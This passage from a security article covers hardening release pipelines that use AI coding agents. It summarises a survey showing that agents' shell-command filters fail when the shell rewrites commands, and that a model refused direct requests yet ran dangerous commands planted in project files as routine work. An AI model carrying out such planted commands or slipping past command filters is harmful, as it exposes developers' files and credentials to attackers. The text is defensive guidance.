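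A person who approves an action needs facts from outside the agent. For a pull request, those are the changed files and the exact commit as GitHub shows them. OWASP suggests that an approving comment include the commit's hash and that the workflow run only that commit, so code changed after approval doesn't run. For an issue, the maintainer should see the raw text, including hidden comments. When someone assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub asks whether the instructions come from the person who assigned it or the person who wrote it.

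A developer who rereads every change outside the agent loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save. People who see many approval requests also start approving them without looking. Having a maintainer approve each of the triage bot's labels would be pointless, because a maintainer who has read the issue could choose the label just as quickly.

Approvals are better reserved for rare actions with serious consequences, such as releases and changes to workflow files. GitHub lets a project name the people who must approve a job before it can publish anything. This safeguard still depends on the approvers' accounts being secure. LiteLLM's October attacker held two engineers' tokens, which was enough to start and approve a release.

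### Agents that need a shell

Many development agents need shell access more than a triage bot does, so their makers often add a filter that blocks dangerous commands. In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI surveyed 11 popular open-source agents, and its *GuardFall* reports that ten left a gap in the protection between the agent and the shell.

Three of the ten had a filter that the researchers defeated. Two had a better filter that still missed some dangerous commands. The rest either had no filter and relied on a person's approval, or ran commands in a container that users could turn off.

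The defeated filters compare the text of a command with a list of dangerous patterns. But the shell rewrites a command before running it, for example by removing quotation marks and filling in variables, so the filter approves something different from what the shell runs. Adding more patterns doesn't fix this. Ordinary programs can also delete or overwrite files when run with certain options, so a list of dangerous program names is never complete.

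An attack also required the model to issue the command, and the command to run without approval or outside the container. The model usually refused when asked directly, but often issued the command when it appeared in a project file as routine work. Neither condition is unusual in an automated pipeline. All the live tests used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Continue, a coding assistant, did best of the 11. It splits a command into parts much as the shell would, examines commands nested inside others, and asks for permission when it can't tell what will run. It let none of 21 disguised commands through without asking for permission. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* credits Continue with blocking all of the tricks, but Adversa AI acknowledges that the design leaves two kinds of gap.

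Continue's protection also depended on someone being there to answer its approval requests. In a live test, its default mode blocked or asked about all 24 commands. When the researchers turned on automatic approval in the command-line version, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run. An unattended workflow needs that setting, so it would lose most of the protection.

As a stopgap, Adversa AI recommends starting the agent with a different home directory, so it doesn't find the developer's keys and cloud credentials in the usual place. This is easy, but a command that names the real directory could still open it. A disposable container with no credentials inside gives stronger protection. In one test, an agent in a container ran a command meant to delete everything, and the files on the host machine were unchanged.

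### Separate caches and credentials for releases

Maintainers should also assume that every check on the bot will eventually fail, and make sure that an attacker still couldn't get access to releases. OWASP advises turning off all caching in workflows that publish releases. It refers maintainers to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for securing the whole pipeline.

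In its guidance for CodeQL, its code scanner, GitHub recommends that projects that can't avoid caching give each workflow its own cache keys and check the files, or a signature on them, before use. Separate keys would not be enough on their own, because Khan found that the machine saving a cache entry could choose any key. A signature works only if jobs that outsiders can influence can't access the signing key. Most projects will find it simpler to download the dependencies again.

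Publishing credentials need the same separation. GitHub can store a secret in an "environment" and release it only to jobs that name that environment. The project can also require a person to approve those jobs. Test versions need their own name and publisher, which Cline's nightly releases lacked.

#### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the stored publishing token, so a compromised scanner elsewhere in the pipeline has no long-lived publishing token to steal. The maintainers tell the package registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. The registry checks GitHub's signed statement against those settings before issuing a short-lived credential.

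The benefit depends on turning off the older method, which Cline had left working.

A hijacked workflow can still make a valid request for the registry's credential, so the job that publishes should be as small as possible. Tests, scanners and AI agents should run in other jobs that can't request the credential, and a person should approve the publishing job before it starts.

### Pinning with verification

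To guard against moved tags like Trivy's, OWASP recommends pinning every action to a full commit hash and checking that the commit belongs to the expected repository.

The extra check matters because a commit in a fork is reachable through the original repository, as in the attack on Cline. An attacker could propose an update that keeps the trusted project's name but replaces the hash with one from their own fork. A reviewer could miss this because the name is familiar and people don't read 40-character hashes. Zizmor, a free workflow scanner, can detect commits that come from a fork.

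The installer must also check that the code it received is the pinned version. Four coding agents skipped this check until Plugin4Shell exposed the mistake. Pinning an action also doesn't pin everything the action downloads, so a project that pins only Google's Gemini action can still receive a new version of Gemini CLI overnight.

### Waiting before an update

Pinned versions keep their old flaws until someone updates them, so OWASP recommends tools such as Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically. Both can wait a few days after a release before proposing it, so others have time to find and report malicious code.

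Waiting three days before installing new releases would have avoided the malicious versions of Cline, Nx, LiteLLM and Amazon Q, which were all withdrawn or replaced in well under three days.

Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem, whether that is a security company's scanner or a user who didn't wait. It would not stop a backdoor that stayed hidden for weeks or protect against moved tags.

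The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes. Maintainers can make an exception for urgent fixes, but only if they know which releases contain one. Vendors that fix flaws quietly, as Anthropic did with Plugin4Shell, make waiting riskier for everyone who relies on it.

### Checking that revoked tokens no longer work

Cline, Aqua Security and LiteLLM all knew that credentials had leaked, tried to replace them, and missed at least one that an attacker later used. OWASP lists the post-mortems from Cline and Trivy as reading for anyone writing an incident plan.

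A team should first revoke every credential that the affected machine could reach, since the team may never learn which ones the attacker copied. It should then make a harmless request with each old credential to confirm that the service refuses it, because a settings page is not sufficient evidence of revocation, as Cline's staff discovered.

After a suspected theft, teams should revoke all the old credentials before creating any replacements. If the old and new credentials overlap, an attacker who still has access could copy the new ones, as may have happened at Aqua. Revoking everything first does stop releases and automated jobs until the new credentials are ready.

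Staff also need the old token to run the test, so they have to keep a secure copy until the service rejects it.
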